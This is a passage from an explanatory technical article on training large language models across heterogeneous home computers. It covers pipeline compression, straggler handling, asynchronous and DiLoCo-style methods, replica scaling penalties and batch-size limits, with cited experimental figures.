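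Every worker has a copy of U, a 5,120 by 51 table of numbers that describes the subspace. Apart from rounding, the rebuilt vector is identical to the original. The backward pass uses the same table. The sender can drop any part of the gradient outside the subspace, because that part doesn't affect the weights of earlier stages.

The 42 MB in the example shrink to 0.42 MB, which takes about 17 milliseconds to send at 200 Mbit/s, or 56 milliseconds at a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s.

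Ramasinghe and colleagues observed that W₁ and W₂ become concentrated in relatively few dimensions even during ordinary training, so restricting the blocks to 1% of the available dimensions may be less drastic than it sounds. Their method also adjusts the subspace every 500 steps to follow the directions in which training pushes the model.

They tested it on a 2-billion-parameter model with one layer on each of eight 24 GB cards. Over simulated 80 Mbit/s links, the model processed 36 tokens per second without compression and 592 with it. An uncompressed version with 100 Gbit/s links processed 603. After 12 hours of training on Wikipedia text, the compressed model had a perplexity of 23.01, compared with 23.08 for the uncompressed model with the faster links. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 cloud GPUs in four regions of the world, with 60 to 350 Mbit/s between consecutive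 stages. With compression, training was as fast as a run in a single region, while the same distributed setup without compression was 13 times slower.

Avraham and colleagues build the restriction into the weights. Each worker stores a narrower table Z₁ in place of the full W₁ and computes W₁ = Z₁ × Uᵀ. It handles W₂ the same way. This makes the body stages about 35% smaller. In a 1-billion-parameter ablation (a test that isolates one design choice), they compared this version with the original method at 51-fold compression. Both loss curves matched that of a centralised run over roughly 10,000 steps, or about 40 billion tokens.

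This is good evidence that the two versions are equivalent, but weaker evidence that compression doesn't harm performance, because Avraham and colleagues don't say whether the centralised run also had the restriction. The centralised comparison run for Pluralis-8B used the same compression, so it doesn't measure the effect either. The clearest test is a smaller one, in which Ramasinghe and colleagues trained a 640-million-parameter model on 12 billion tokens, about the best amount of data for its size. Perplexity was 12.53 with compression and 12.61 without. No one knows whether 100-fold compression would still be harmless in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

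Very long texts can exceed a card's memory even when the model's weights fit. The usual solution is to divide the text among several devices, but each device then needs attention data from all the others in every layer. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026) reports using a related method to compress this data by more than 95% without loss of quality. The tests used billion-parameter models, texts of over 100,000 tokens and 300 Mbit/s links.

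### The slowest stage sets the pace

Every sample must pass through every stage, so all stages process the same number of samples per second. If the head could handle 100 samples per second, the body stages 150 and the tail 80, the pipeline would handle 80, and the head and body stages would have unused capacity.

Avraham and colleagues measured each stage of the Pluralis-8B run during its fastest period. The times are medians for one pass. One TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second.

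| Stage | Computing | Waiting for data | Utilisation | Combined rated peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 293 ms | 19 ms | 38.9% | 4,030 TFLOP/s |
| Five body stages | 255–306 ms | 128–150 ms | 18.6–22.4% | 27,658 TFLOP/s |
| Tail | 501 ms | 23 ms | 36.0% | 8,061 TFLOP/s |
| Whole pipeline | – | – | 24.2% | 39,749 TFLOP/s |

The tail was the bottleneck, even though it had twice the head's computing power, because its output layer takes a lot of computation. Pluralis could have added machines there, but decided that more copies of the stage would drift apart and slow learning more than the extra speed would help.

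The body stages had 70% of the pool's rated computing power and used about a fifth of it. Some of the unused capacity was intentional. Only the body stages were open to contributors, and Pluralis kept spare capacity there so that departures would not slow the run. The head and tail ran entirely on Pluralis's own cloud machines. Workers in the body stages processed an average of 1.1 samples per pass, compared with almost three at the head and tail, which means they rarely had work queued.

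Contributors also spent time waiting on their connections. A fast card on a slow connection waited 1.5 to 1.9 times as long as it computed. Connections faster than the 200 Mbit/s minimum didn't make contributors more productive, so Avraham and colleagues conclude that the delay of each transfer mattered more than its size. The measurements don't show how much of the low utilisation came from these delays and how much from the spare capacity.

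A pool can also develop a new bottleneck when people leave. Around step 38,000, one body stage lost a large share of its computing power, and the whole pipeline slowed down. To keep the stages balanced, Agora's admission server, the Authorizer, checks each new device's hardware and connection and assigns the device to a stage that is short of capacity. Contributors can't choose the stage themselves. Over the run, each of the five body stages had between 19.5% and 20.4% of the contributed machines. The server can also assign stronger devices to more demanding stages, but the five body stages were all the same size.

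Larger models need more stages, and compression doesn't shorten the delay that each stage adds. A 24 GB card can hold 3 billion weights if half its memory is available for weights and gradients, which together take 4 bytes per weight. A 70-billion-parameter model then needs about 24 stages, and a trillion-parameter model needs about 330. In Agora, each sample makes two round trips per stage between trainer and worker. At the contributors' median delay of 28 milliseconds, 330 stages would add about 18 seconds per sample.

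Additional trainers can keep the workers busy during those seconds, but they put more load on the shared directory that Agora's machines use to find each other. Even in the seven-stage run, the directory's response times increased roughly tenfold when contributors joined. Ramasinghe and colleagues used 32 stages for their 8-billion-parameter model, but ran them on cloud machines. Pipelines with hundreds of stages on home computers remain untested.

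### Alternatives to a deep pipeline

A mixture-of-experts model can also be split by expert. Many of its layers contain a set of parallel sub-networks, the experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Learning@home, a volunteer-computing system from 2020, put the experts on different people's machines. Each machine needs memory for only its own experts, and if one goes offline, the router can choose experts on other machines. Learning@home's developers tested the idea on small networks.

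The difficulty with spreading experts across devices is the traffic between them. In a pipeline, a token's vector crosses the internet only between stages, but here it has to travel to several experts and back in every layer that contains them. If each token in the 4,096-token example went to eight experts, a single layer would send out about 335 MB and receive as much back. Avraham and colleagues note that even in a datacentre, DeepSeek-V3's developers limited the number of machines each token could be sent to.

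SPES, a more recent method, avoids this traffic by having each device train only some of the experts and periodically exchange the results with other devices. A device needs gradients and optimizer data only for the experts it trains. But to process text without help from other devices, it still has to store the other experts' weights, which limits a 24 GB card to fewer than 12 billion parameters at 16 bits each. The method has worked for models with a few billion parameters.

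Federated learning handles weak devices differently. In HeteroFL and FjORD, both from 2021, a weak device trains a narrower version of the model, made from part of each weight matrix. A version with half the width has about a quarter of the weights. The server then averages each weight over the devices that trained it. Some participants must be able to hold the full model, because weights outside the largest version receive no training. If a pool had only 24 GB cards that could each train 1.5 billion parameters, they would all train the same 2% or so of a 70-billion-parameter model. The published experiments used small image and text models, far below a billion parameters.

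Block-wise training needs no signals between stages. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, give each block of layers a task that it can learn alone, so a device needs only its own block and a small shared table of embeddings. Devices that train the same block average their updates. Each block receives the preceding text and a version of the correct answer partly obscured by random noise, and learns to recover the answer. Different blocks specialise in different amounts of noise. To generate text, the finished model starts from pure noise, and the blocks remove it one after another.

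BlockTrain reached a loss of 1.36 when predicting Wikipedia text one byte at a time, compared with about 1.32 for a conventionally trained model. In a shorter test, three machines in different places trained one block each over the public internet and reached a loss of 1.81.

However, the models were tiny, and the one that reached 1.36 had about 40 million parameters. The 75.8-billion-parameter figure in the same paper comes from a speed test of text generation with random weights. Toth and Oprisa also state that a worker needs about 500 times less optimizer memory than the full model, but their numbers don't support this. They give 0.198 GiB for one block and 100.54 GiB for the full model, which consists of only three such blocks, so the saving should be about threefold.

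The paper's most important result for small devices comes from a series of short runs that split 12 layers into blocks of different sizes. The loss was 2.20 with three blocks of four layers, 2.56 with four blocks of three, 2.64 with six blocks of two, and 2.73 with twelve single-layer blocks. Cutting the model into smaller pieces to save memory made it worse because each block needs enough layers to solve its task alone.

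## Dividing the work between fast and slow devices

Several devices usually hold the same part of the model, however the operator splits it, and they are rarely equally fast. Suppose three devices process 10, 5 and 1 samples per second and share a batch of 96. With 32 samples each, they need 3.2, 6.4 and 32 seconds. If no device can start the next step until all have finished, the step takes 32 seconds, and the fastest device is idle for 90% of that time. The third device is a straggler, meaning a device so slow that the others must wait for it.

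Shares of 60, 30 and 6 samples would let all three devices finish in 6 seconds. Together they process 16 samples per second, so no other division would finish the 96 samples sooner.

If the shares had to be equal, the operator would do better to drop the straggler, because the other two devices would need only 9.6 seconds to process 48 samples each. With proportional shares, the straggler raises the pool's speed from 15 to 16 samples per second, or by just under 7%. It is worth keeping only if including it doesn't cancel that gain, for example by lengthening weight exchanges or making the model learn less from each sample.

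### Shares in proportion to speed

The simplest remedy is to measure how fast each device is and divide the batch accordingly:

share of device i = batch size × speed of i ÷ total speed

When the devices combine their gradients, each gradient has to count in proportion to the number of samples it was computed from. Otherwise the straggler's 6 samples would count as much as the fastest device's 60. All devices start the step with identical model weights, so the result is the same as in ordinary training and statistical efficiency doesn't suffer.

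This rule relies on a forecast of each device's speed, which can be wrong. If the straggler's owner starts a video game and the device slows to half its speed, its 6 samples take 12 seconds and the whole pool runs at half speed. Giving the straggler a smaller share of the samples also reduces only its computing time. The straggler still has to exchange a complete gradient, so a device on a poor connection can hold up the others even with almost no work to do.

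Agora, the software behind Pluralis-8B, hands out one sample at a time, so it needs no forecast for the whole batch. For each stage, a trainer (the process that sends samples through the pipeline) keeps a running total of the seconds of work it has given each worker. It sends the next sample to the worker with the lowest total and immediately adds the estimated time for the task, based on that worker's measured speed. In the example, the three devices take 0.1, 0.2 and 1 second per sample. Once the slowest device has received one sample, its total stays at 1 second until the other two catch up, by which time they have received ten and five samples.

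Every completed task updates the speed estimate, so a device that slows down soon gets less work. A new device starts with a balance equal to the highest in its stage. If it started at zero, the trainer would send it every sample until it caught up with devices that had been running for days.

The trainer can choose a worker only for the forward pass, because the backward pass has to run on the same worker. If that worker slows down between the two passes, the samples it has accepted will be late, and the trainer can't move them to another worker without restarting them.

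In Agora, unlike in ordinary training, giving a slow device a smaller share of the work makes its updates noisier. According to Avraham and colleagues, a stage takes an optimizer step once its workers have together processed 2,048 samples, but each worker updates its own weights using only its own samples. The three devices in the example would process 1,280, 640 and 128 of the 2,048. The slowest would take as many steps as the fastest but base each one on a tenth of the data. When the workers later average their weights, Agora counts each worker in proportion to the number of samples it has processed since the previous round, which limits the harm.

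Avraham and colleagues tested this on a 1-billion-parameter model with batch ratios of 2:1, 4:1 and 10:1 between replicas, and report that training tolerates differences of up to 10:1. That is encouraging, since a tenfold gap would cover many combinations of gaming cards. But the model was small, and the public run was not a hard test of the result. Pluralis admitted only five models of graphics card, all with at least 24 GB of memory, so its fastest and slowest contributors were much closer in speed than they would be in a pool open to any home computer.

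### More local steps for faster devices

In methods like DiLoCo, where replicas train alone between exchanges, the operator can vary the number of local steps instead of the batch size. Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling*, a study from Google DeepMind, call this Dynamic Local Updates:

local steps of device i = H × speed of i ÷ speed of the fastest device, rounded down

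If the fastest device takes H = 50 steps, the other two take 25 and 5, and all three finish together. Each device uses its normal batch size, so even the slowest one computes every step on a full batch.

But a replica that has taken 50 steps has moved much further from the shared weights than one that has taken 5. A plain average counts both changes equally, so the slower device's small change dilutes the progress of the others. Rounding down the number of steps also excludes any device less than a fiftieth as fast as the fastest one. And the speed estimate has to hold for a whole round, which lasted 20 minutes in Covenant-72B, rather than for a single step, so a contributor who slows their device by starting a video game mid-round delays everyone.

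### Updates that arrive late

With an asynchronous server, devices never wait for each other. As soon as a device sends its update, the server applies it and returns the latest weights, and the device starts its next round. Devices can therefore run at different speeds without anyone having to predict those speeds.

The drawback is that slower devices return stale updates. While the straggler in the example completes one round of, say, 50 steps, the fastest device completes ten rounds and the other device completes five. The model has therefore changed 15 times since the straggler received its copy. The straggler's update was computed to reduce the loss at the old weights, and it may not reduce the loss at the current ones.

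Liu and colleagues tried three common corrections. The first discounts an update according to its age:

update ← update ÷ √(1 + staleness)

At a staleness of 15, the straggler's work counts for a quarter. The second correction adds a cut-off and discards anything more than 10 versions old. In the example, the server would throw away everything the straggler ever sent, and its owner would pay for electricity that did nothing for the model. Delay compensation, the third, tries to repair the update instead. It estimates how the gradient would have changed as the weights moved from the old version to the current one:

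corrected gradient ≈ old gradient + λ × (old gradient)² × (current weights − old weights)

The squared gradient approximates the curvature of the loss with little computation, and the operator has to tune λ. The formula was designed for single gradients, but each update here is the sum of many local steps.

None of these corrections helped much. Liu and colleagues tested them on a 20-million-parameter model already trained for 24,000 steps, using four devices with simulated speeds. DiLoCo, in which all replicas wait for each other, reached a perplexity of 41.35. The plain asynchronous version did worse, at 44.27, and discounting old updates lowered that only slightly.

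The asynchronous version also reached 44.27 when all four devices were equally fast, so differences in speed can't be the main cause. Liu and colleagues trace much of the problem to momentum, the part of the outer update that carries over from earlier rounds. If four devices finish at the same moment with identical updates, a synchronous server averages them and applies the result once. An asynchronous server applies them one after another, and each adds to the momentum that amplifies the next.

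With a momentum factor of 0.9, the four updates move the weights about 1.6 times as far as the single average would, even if the server first scales each one down to a quarter. The momentum from earlier rounds also fades to 66% of its former strength instead of 90%. A lower learning rate can't correct both errors, since it would reduce both effects and the second is already too weak.

### Collecting updates before applying them

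Buffered aggregation comes from federated learning. In the FedBuff algorithm, the server collects incoming updates in a buffer and changes the model only when the buffer holds a set number of them. Devices still don't wait for each other, but the server applies momentum once per buffer rather than once per update.

In the example, the three devices send 16 updates in the time the straggler needs for one. With a buffer of four, the model changes about four times instead of 16, so the straggler's work is less out of date when it arrives. A larger buffer reduces staleness further, but the model changes less often. Fast devices also fill most of the buffer, which is a serious problem in federated learning because the model learns mostly from the private data of people with fast phones. In pooled training, however, the operator decides which data each device trains on, and Liu and colleagues give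 the next free device a part of the data that has fallen behind.

Of the existing methods tested, a version of FedBuff came closest to synchronous DiLoCo, though it was unstable early in training. The new method, Delayed Nesterov, applies every update immediately but refreshes the momentum only once every N updates. Combined with Dynamic Local Updates and a short grace period, in which the server waits for devices that are about to finish, it reached a perplexity of 41.13 with devices of very different speeds, slightly better than synchronous DiLoCo and in much less time.

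The two methods were practically equal (17.26 against 17.23) on the largest model in the study, which had only 150 million parameters. With 16 devices and the 20-million-parameter model, ordinary training with a batch 16 times the normal size beat both methods.

A later test was less favourable. *GeoMesh* (2026) proposes a rival method that keeps replicas synchronous but balances their workloads, and compares it with a reimplementation of Delayed Nesterov and Dynamic Local Updates on a 150-million-parameter model. The asynchronous method processed its training text in 7.0 hours, compared with 12.0 for DiLoCo, but the model learned so much less from it that reaching the same quality took longer than with DiLoCo. *GeoMesh*'s own method took 2.8 hours, and its final perplexity was clearly better. Developers rarely tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own, and the reimplementation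 also relied on a guess at the length of the grace period, which Liu and colleagues don't give. Even so, the 2024 result may not carry over to a new setting.

### A short wait instead of a long one

Google has since built a system between these extremes, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). It divides the available chips into "learners", each of which trains a full copy of the model. A central program, the syncer, holds the shared weights.

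1. Each learner trains on its own data without stopping. After every step it reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since its last update.
2. The model consists of 24 fragments, and one of them is due for synchronisation at every step. The syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. The quorum can be as low as one.
3. The syncer then allows a grace window in which more learners can report.
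4. It collects the fragment from all learners that have reported, combines the versions and applies an outer update, as in DiLoCo.
5. It sends the result to all learners, which replace their own copy of the fragment. A learner that missed the deadline keeps training and takes part again later.

The grace window costs no time because the learners have other work while a fragment is on its way. The new version is due two steps after the exchange begins, so the syncer can calculate how long it can afford to wait:

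slack = 2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronise)

The slack is 10 seconds if a step takes 10 seconds, the quorum arrives after 4 and synchronising takes 6. The syncer uses only part of this slack and leaves the rest as a safety margin.

Learners of different speeds will have done different amounts of work, so each version of a fragment counts according to a weight:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

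The first factor gives more weight to learners that process more data, and the second to learners with larger batches, whose steps are less noisy. If the three devices in the example were learners with equal batch sizes, their weights would be in the ratio 10:5:1, matching their speeds. If they instead took the same number of steps, with batch sizes proportional to their speeds, the ratio would be 100:25:1, and the slowest would process 6% of the tokens but have only 0.8% of the weight in the average.

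Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested the design with eight learners on two generations of Google's TPU chips. The slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added random speed differences of another 10%. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens. Goodput is the share of available time spent on useful training steps. The scores are averages over standard tests of text and image understanding.

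| Rule for the syncer | Goodput | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for one learner | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for one learner, then a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, the syncer usually combined only one learner's work at a time, and the model got much worse. A pause that delayed no learner was enough to restore the quality. This is the most relevant evidence on asynchronous methods for large models, but the speed gap was tiny compared with the tenfold gap in the example. A grace window of one normal step will rarely include a learner that takes ten times as long per step.

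The same mechanism helps when learners fail or come and go. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight learners achieved 88% goodput, compared with 58% for an ordinary run that could shrink and continue after a failure. A 5-billion-parameter model trained under these simulated failures scored about the same with either system, at 69.8 and 69.7 respectively on text, and 58.6 and 59.4 on images.

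In another test, Douillard, Rush and colleagues imitated a day-night cycle, which a pool of home computers would also have. Four learners were always available, and up to twelve more joined for half of the computation. Training took 62% of the original time, as one would expect if joining caused no delay, since doing half the work at normal speed and half at four times that speed would take 62.5%. With the conventional method, the same extra chips reduced the time only to 80%.

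Each learner in these experiments was a group of datacentre chips working in lockstep. If gaming PCs are each too small to hold the whole model, a learner would have to be a complete pipeline spread over many homes. One slow home would still delay the rest of its pipeline, because the syncer can only make up for differences between learners, not within them. The experiments also had at most 16 learners, all in datacentres and connected to a dependable central program.

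### When to ignore the slowest devices

Discarding a contributor's work looks wasteful, but there is a mathematical result on when it is the right choice. Tyurin and Richtárik (2023), in *Optimal Time Complexities of Parallel Stochastic Optimization Methods*, consider n workers that all hold the same model and draw samples from the same data. Worker i needs τᵢ seconds to compute one gradient, and the workers are numbered from fastest to slowest. Tyurin and Richtárik prove that no method of a very general kind, which includes the usual optimizers, can guarantee to finish faster than

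time ≈ min over m of [ h(m) × ( LΔ/ε + σ²LΔ/(mε²) ) ]

up to a constant factor, and they give a method that achieves this. The terms have the following meanings:

- ε is the target. Training counts as finished when the expected squared length of the gradient is at most ε, so that the loss is nearly flat.
- Δ is the distance between the loss at the start and the lowest possible loss.
- L limits how abruptly the gradient can change from one set of weights to another. A larger L forces the optimizer to take smaller steps.
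- σ² is the noise in a gradient that comes from looking at one sample instead of all the data.
- h(m) is the harmonic mean of the m fastest workers' times, which equals m divided by their combined speed.

The first term in the round brackets, LΔ/ε, is the number of steps that training would need with perfect gradients. More workers can't reduce it, because each step depends on the one before. The second term is the extra work needed to average out the noise, and m workers can share it. "Min over m" means using the m fastest workers, with m chosen to make the total as small as possible.

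The result is easier to read with S = σ²/ε, which is roughly the number of samples worth averaging in one step. If vᵢ is the speed of worker i, in samples per second, the formula becomes:

time ≈ LΔ/ε × (m + S) ÷ (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ)

Another worker adds 1 to the top of the fraction and its speed to the bottom. This makes the fraction smaller only if the worker's speed is greater than the current total speed divided by m + S. In the example, the first two devices have a total speed of 15, so the straggler, with a speed of 1, is worth including only if 1 is greater than 15 ÷ (2 + S), or S is above 13. With S = 96, including it reduces the time slightly, from 6.5 to 6.2 (in units of LΔ/ε). With S = 8, including it would increase the time from 0.67 to 0.69.

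Tyurin and Richtárik's method, Rennala SGD, leads to the right decision without anyone measuring the speeds. The server sends out the current weights, and every worker keeps computing gradients from them. Once the server has S gradients, it averages them, takes a step and sends out new weights. It discards any gradient computed from older weights. With S = 8, the two faster devices in the example deliver enough gradients in 0.6 seconds. The straggler needs a second to compute one gradient, so its work always arrives too late to be used. With S = 96, a step takes about 6 seconds, and the straggler contributes about six gradients each time.

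For plain asynchronous training, the best guarantees known at the time always included every device. Suppose a hundred devices that each process only 0.01 samples per second joined the example with S = 96. They would raise the pool's total speed from 16 to 17 samples per second, but the guaranteed time would almost double, from 6.2 to 11.7. Rennala SGD would leave them out and stay at 6.2. These guarantees cover the worst case, so plain asynchronous training may do better in practice. For synchronous training that waits for every device, the corresponding time is 33 with only the original three devices.

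The minimum speed at which a device is worth including depends mainly on how many workers share a batch. As a rough illustration, take S to be 2,048, the number of samples per step in Pluralis-8B. In a stage with 15 equally fast workers, a newcomer would be worth including if it had 0.7% of their speed, so a small pool can accept almost any device. If 15,000 workers shared the same 2,048 samples, it would need 88% of their speed, because there would be far more workers than useful samples. Larger runs use larger batches, which lowers the threshold. At DeepSeek-V3's maximum of 63 million tokens, or about 15,400 samples of the same length, the threshold for joining 15,000 workers would be 49%, so a very large pool would still have to exclude slower devices.

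These percentages are too rough to use as strict cutoffs for admitting devices, because the theorem holds only up to a constant factor and S is hard to measure in a real run and changes during training. The theorem also assumes that sending gradients takes no time, that every worker can compute a gradient for the whole model, and that each worker's speed never changes. *Tight Time Complexities in Parallel Stochastic Optimization with Arbitrary Computation Dynamics* (2024) drops the fixed-speed assumption and finds that Rennala SGD remains optimal even when speeds vary over time and are not known in advance. *Rennala MVR* (2026) improves on Rennala SGD by reducing the noise in the gradients, but this result requires a stricter assumption about how smooth the loss is.

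Whether the operator can ignore a straggler also depends on the data. Tyurin and Richtárik prove a separate result for workers that each hold different data, as in federated learning. In that case, the slowest worker's time always remains in the formula because no other worker has its data. Pooled training on public text avoids this problem because the operator can give the straggler's samples to another device. A pipeline has a similar problem if a slow device holds the only copy of a stage, since every sample must pass through that device.

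### What remains after the waiting is gone

All of these rules raise the utilisation part of effective compute by letting devices train when they would otherwise wait for other devices. But a device also waits for its own connection, and faster cards lose more from this, so a card's advertised FLOP/s are a poor guide to what it will contribute. In the body stages of Pluralis-8B, the typical worker waited for data about half as long as it computed. If the waiting time stayed the same, a card with twice the computing speed would complete only 1.5 times as many passes, and a card with ten times the speed only 2.5 times as many.

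Avraham and colleagues report that the delay of each transfer and the class of graphics card both limited throughput in the live run. The body stages had spare capacity, so a device that processed few samples may have been slow, or it may have received little work. In a simulated stage with delays of 100 milliseconds, adding trainers reduced the time workers spent waiting, because it kept more samples in circulation. Beyond a certain number, extra trainers did not help, because the workers were already computing most of the time.

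Memory is a stricter limit than speed. A router can send fewer samples to a slow card, but a card without enough memory to hold the stage can't process any. Pluralis excluded every card with less than 24 GB, however fast, and every computer with a delay of more than 80 milliseconds, so its good results with mixed hardware come only from machines that met both requirements.

An operator should judge an assignment rule by how long the pool takes to reach a given loss, not by how busy the cards are, because a busy card that works from old weights can lower statistical efficiency. In the *GeoMesh* test, the asynchronous method did worse than DiLoCo by that measure, even though it processed the same text in little more than half the time.

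No rule for dividing the work can make the pool faster than the combined speed of its devices. To replace one device that processes 10 samples per second, an operator needs ten that each process 1 sample per second, and each of those ten holds its own copy of the same stage, which must be kept in sync with the others.

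## Why each added device contributes less

Doubling the number of devices in a pool doesn't double its effective compute, even if every home connection is fast enough and no device waits for a slower one. An operator can use the extra devices to run more copies of the model, but copies that train separately learn less from the same text. The extra devices can also process more text per update, but this helps only up to a point. However many devices there are, each update has to wait for the previous one, because it starts from the weights that one produced.

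### Replicas drift apart

When replicas train separately between exchanges, each fits the quirks of its own samples as well as the patterns common to all the text. Averaging removes some of the quirks but not all of them, because by then each replica has computed many of its gradients at weights that no other replica shares.

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured how adding replicas affects DiLoCo, the method in which replicas take many local steps between exchanges. They trained seven models with between 35 million and 2.4 billion parameters, each on 20 tokens per parameter, and the replicas exchanged their changes every 30 steps. The replicas split each batch, so with eight replicas each one processed an eighth of it. For every combination of model size and replica count, they searched for the best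 learning rates and batch size, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the differences. They then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, using at most four replicas and settings extrapolated from the smaller models.

The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than with ordinary data parallelism:

| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
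| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

A single DiLoCo replica does better than ordinary training because the outer update, with its momentum, helps even when there are no other replicas to average with. Comparing multi-replica DiLoCo with ordinary training therefore understates the harm from splitting the work. At 2.4 billion parameters, going from one replica to eight raised the loss by 1.5%.

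These percentages look small, but loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, loss is proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. With 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with N², so:

extra compute factor ≈ (loss ratio)^(2 ÷ 0.0953)

Offsetting a 1% higher loss therefore takes about 23% more compute. By this conversion, training with eight replicas needs 2.2 times the compute of ordinary training at 35 million parameters and 1.25 times at 2.4 billion.

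Epoch AI summarises the same study in a single number: going from one replica to eight is equivalent to losing a factor of 1.5 in training compute. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, the penalty for R replicas is:

1.5^(log R ÷ log 8) ≈ R^0.195

At 10,000 replicas this gives a factor of 6, or a statistical efficiency of about 17%. Doubling the number of replicas would raise effective compute by 75%. One more replica added to a pool of 10,000 would contribute only about 13% of what a replica achieves alone.

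Epoch AI calls this extrapolation to 10,000 replicas naive, and Charles and colleagues tested at most eight. The estimated penalty also depends on which curve is used. A formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their DiLoCo runs together, in which loss grows with R^0.0116, gives a penalty of 1.6 at eight replicas and almost 9 at 10,000.

The penalty might be smaller for larger models. It fell steadily as models grew to 2.4 billion parameters, and the separate curves for each replica count imply that four replicas should match ordinary training at about 4 billion parameters and eight at about 10 billion. The large runs didn't confirm this for four replicas, where the loss was 0.26% above ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. (The paper prints 0.18% for the 4-billion model, which doesn't match the losses beside it.) Better tuning might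 have closed the gap, since Charles and colleagues didn't search for the best settings at these sizes.

A later Google study, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, found more encouraging results. Training with eight learners matched ordinary training on standard tests at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. But test scores are a coarser measure than loss and could easily miss a 1% gap.

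Results with many more replicas come only from small models. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), DiLoCo with 128 replicas of a 178-million-parameter model ended with a loss 16.5% above that of ordinary training, while the joint formula from the Google study predicts about 6%. The paper's method, IsoLoCo, which borrows a technique for merging separately trained models, reduced the gap to 9.7%. At the exchange rate above, these gaps correspond to compute penalties of roughly 25-fold and 7-fold. The conversion is crude for gaps this large, and a bigger model would probably do better, but the factor of 6 at 10,000 replicas could be too optimistic.

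In the 128-replica tests by Cagnasso and colleagues, the penalty depended mainly on how many partners each replica contacted.

Researchers disagree about whether longer gaps between exchanges hurt larger models more. Charles and colleagues tried gaps of up to 300 local steps and found that longer gaps hurt larger models less. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports that gaps of 1,000 local steps made little difference to a model with 160 million parameters but clearly harmed models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. The 160-million model was trained on different text from the 600-million one, so size may not be the reason.

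Part of the loss of quality comes from the small batch each replica receives. AdamW scales each weight's update using a running average of its squared gradients. A replica that sees few samples estimates this average poorly, and averaging the replicas later can't correct updates they have already scaled wrongly. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) traces the loss to these effects. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) reaches a compatible result for a simpler optimizer. With that optimizer, several replicas produce more noise than one if the total batch stays the same, but adding replicas always helps if each brings a full batch of its own.

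An operator could therefore avoid some of the penalty by giving each new replica as many samples as each existing one has, but then the total batch grows with the pool.

### Larger batches stop helping

A gradient computed from a batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the training text. If the batch is small, doubling it improves the estimate enough to halve the number of training steps. Twice as many devices then finish in half the time without wasting any compute. Once the estimate is good, further samples barely improve it.

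McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues described this trade-off in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018):

(S ÷ S_min − 1) × (E ÷ E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, and E is the amount of data, counted in samples or tokens. S_min is the number of steps that would suffice with an unlimited batch, and E_min is the amount of data that would suffice with very small batches. The critical batch size is E_min ÷ S_min, a definition that *Power Lines* (2025) also uses for language models. At this size, training needs twice the minimum of both:

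| Batch size | Steps | Data and compute |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the critical size | 11 × minimum | 1.1 × minimum |
| Critical size | 2 × minimum | 2 × minimum |
| Ten times the critical size | 1.1 × minimum | 11 × minimum |

If an operator training at the critical batch size recruits ten times as many devices to process a batch ten times as large, training takes 55% as long but uses 5.5 times the compute.

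For language models, the critical size depends mainly on the amount of training text. *Power Lines* cites a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, who found little change with model size and fitted this rule to a model with 302 million parameters:

critical batch size ≈ 22.91 × D^0.47

D is the number of training tokens, and the result is also in tokens. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* quotes the same rule with 17.75 in place of 22.91. For Pluralis-8B's 500 billion tokens, the two versions give 5.6 and 7.2 million. Avraham and colleagues used batches of 8.4 million tokens. For DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, the rule gives 27 to 35 million, and its developers used up to 63 million. Neither run had much room to use more devices by enlarging the batch.

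The rule comes from a small model, so applying it to these runs is a large extrapolation, and other training methods may allow larger batches. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a test with 10.4 billion tokens, for which the rule gives a critical batch size of about 1 million tokens. With the learning rate tuned for each batch size, the best loss differed by at most 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and 1 million tokens, and by at most 0.004 at 2 million. The researchers conclude that all of these sizes were below the critical one. If that holds for larger runs, the limit is higher than the rule suggests, but the test doesn't show by how much.

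DiLoCo also raises the optimal batch size, meaning the size that gives the best final model. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes this from the critical batch size. According to the fit by Charles and colleagues, the optimal size grows with R^0.34, where R is the number of replicas. With eight times as many replicas, the best batch is only about twice as large, so each replica gets about a quarter as many samples. If the fit held up to 10,000 replicas, the best batch would be 23 times as large as for one replica, and each replica's share would be more than 400 times smaller.

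Longer training runs can also use larger batches. By Zhang and colleagues' rule, training on ten times as much text raises the critical batch size about threefold, so the run still needs 3.4 times as many updates.

### Updates have to follow one another

A run of DeepSeek-V3's length takes about 235,000 updates. Pluralis-8B needed around 50 seconds for each of its own:

235,000 × 50 s ≈ 136 days

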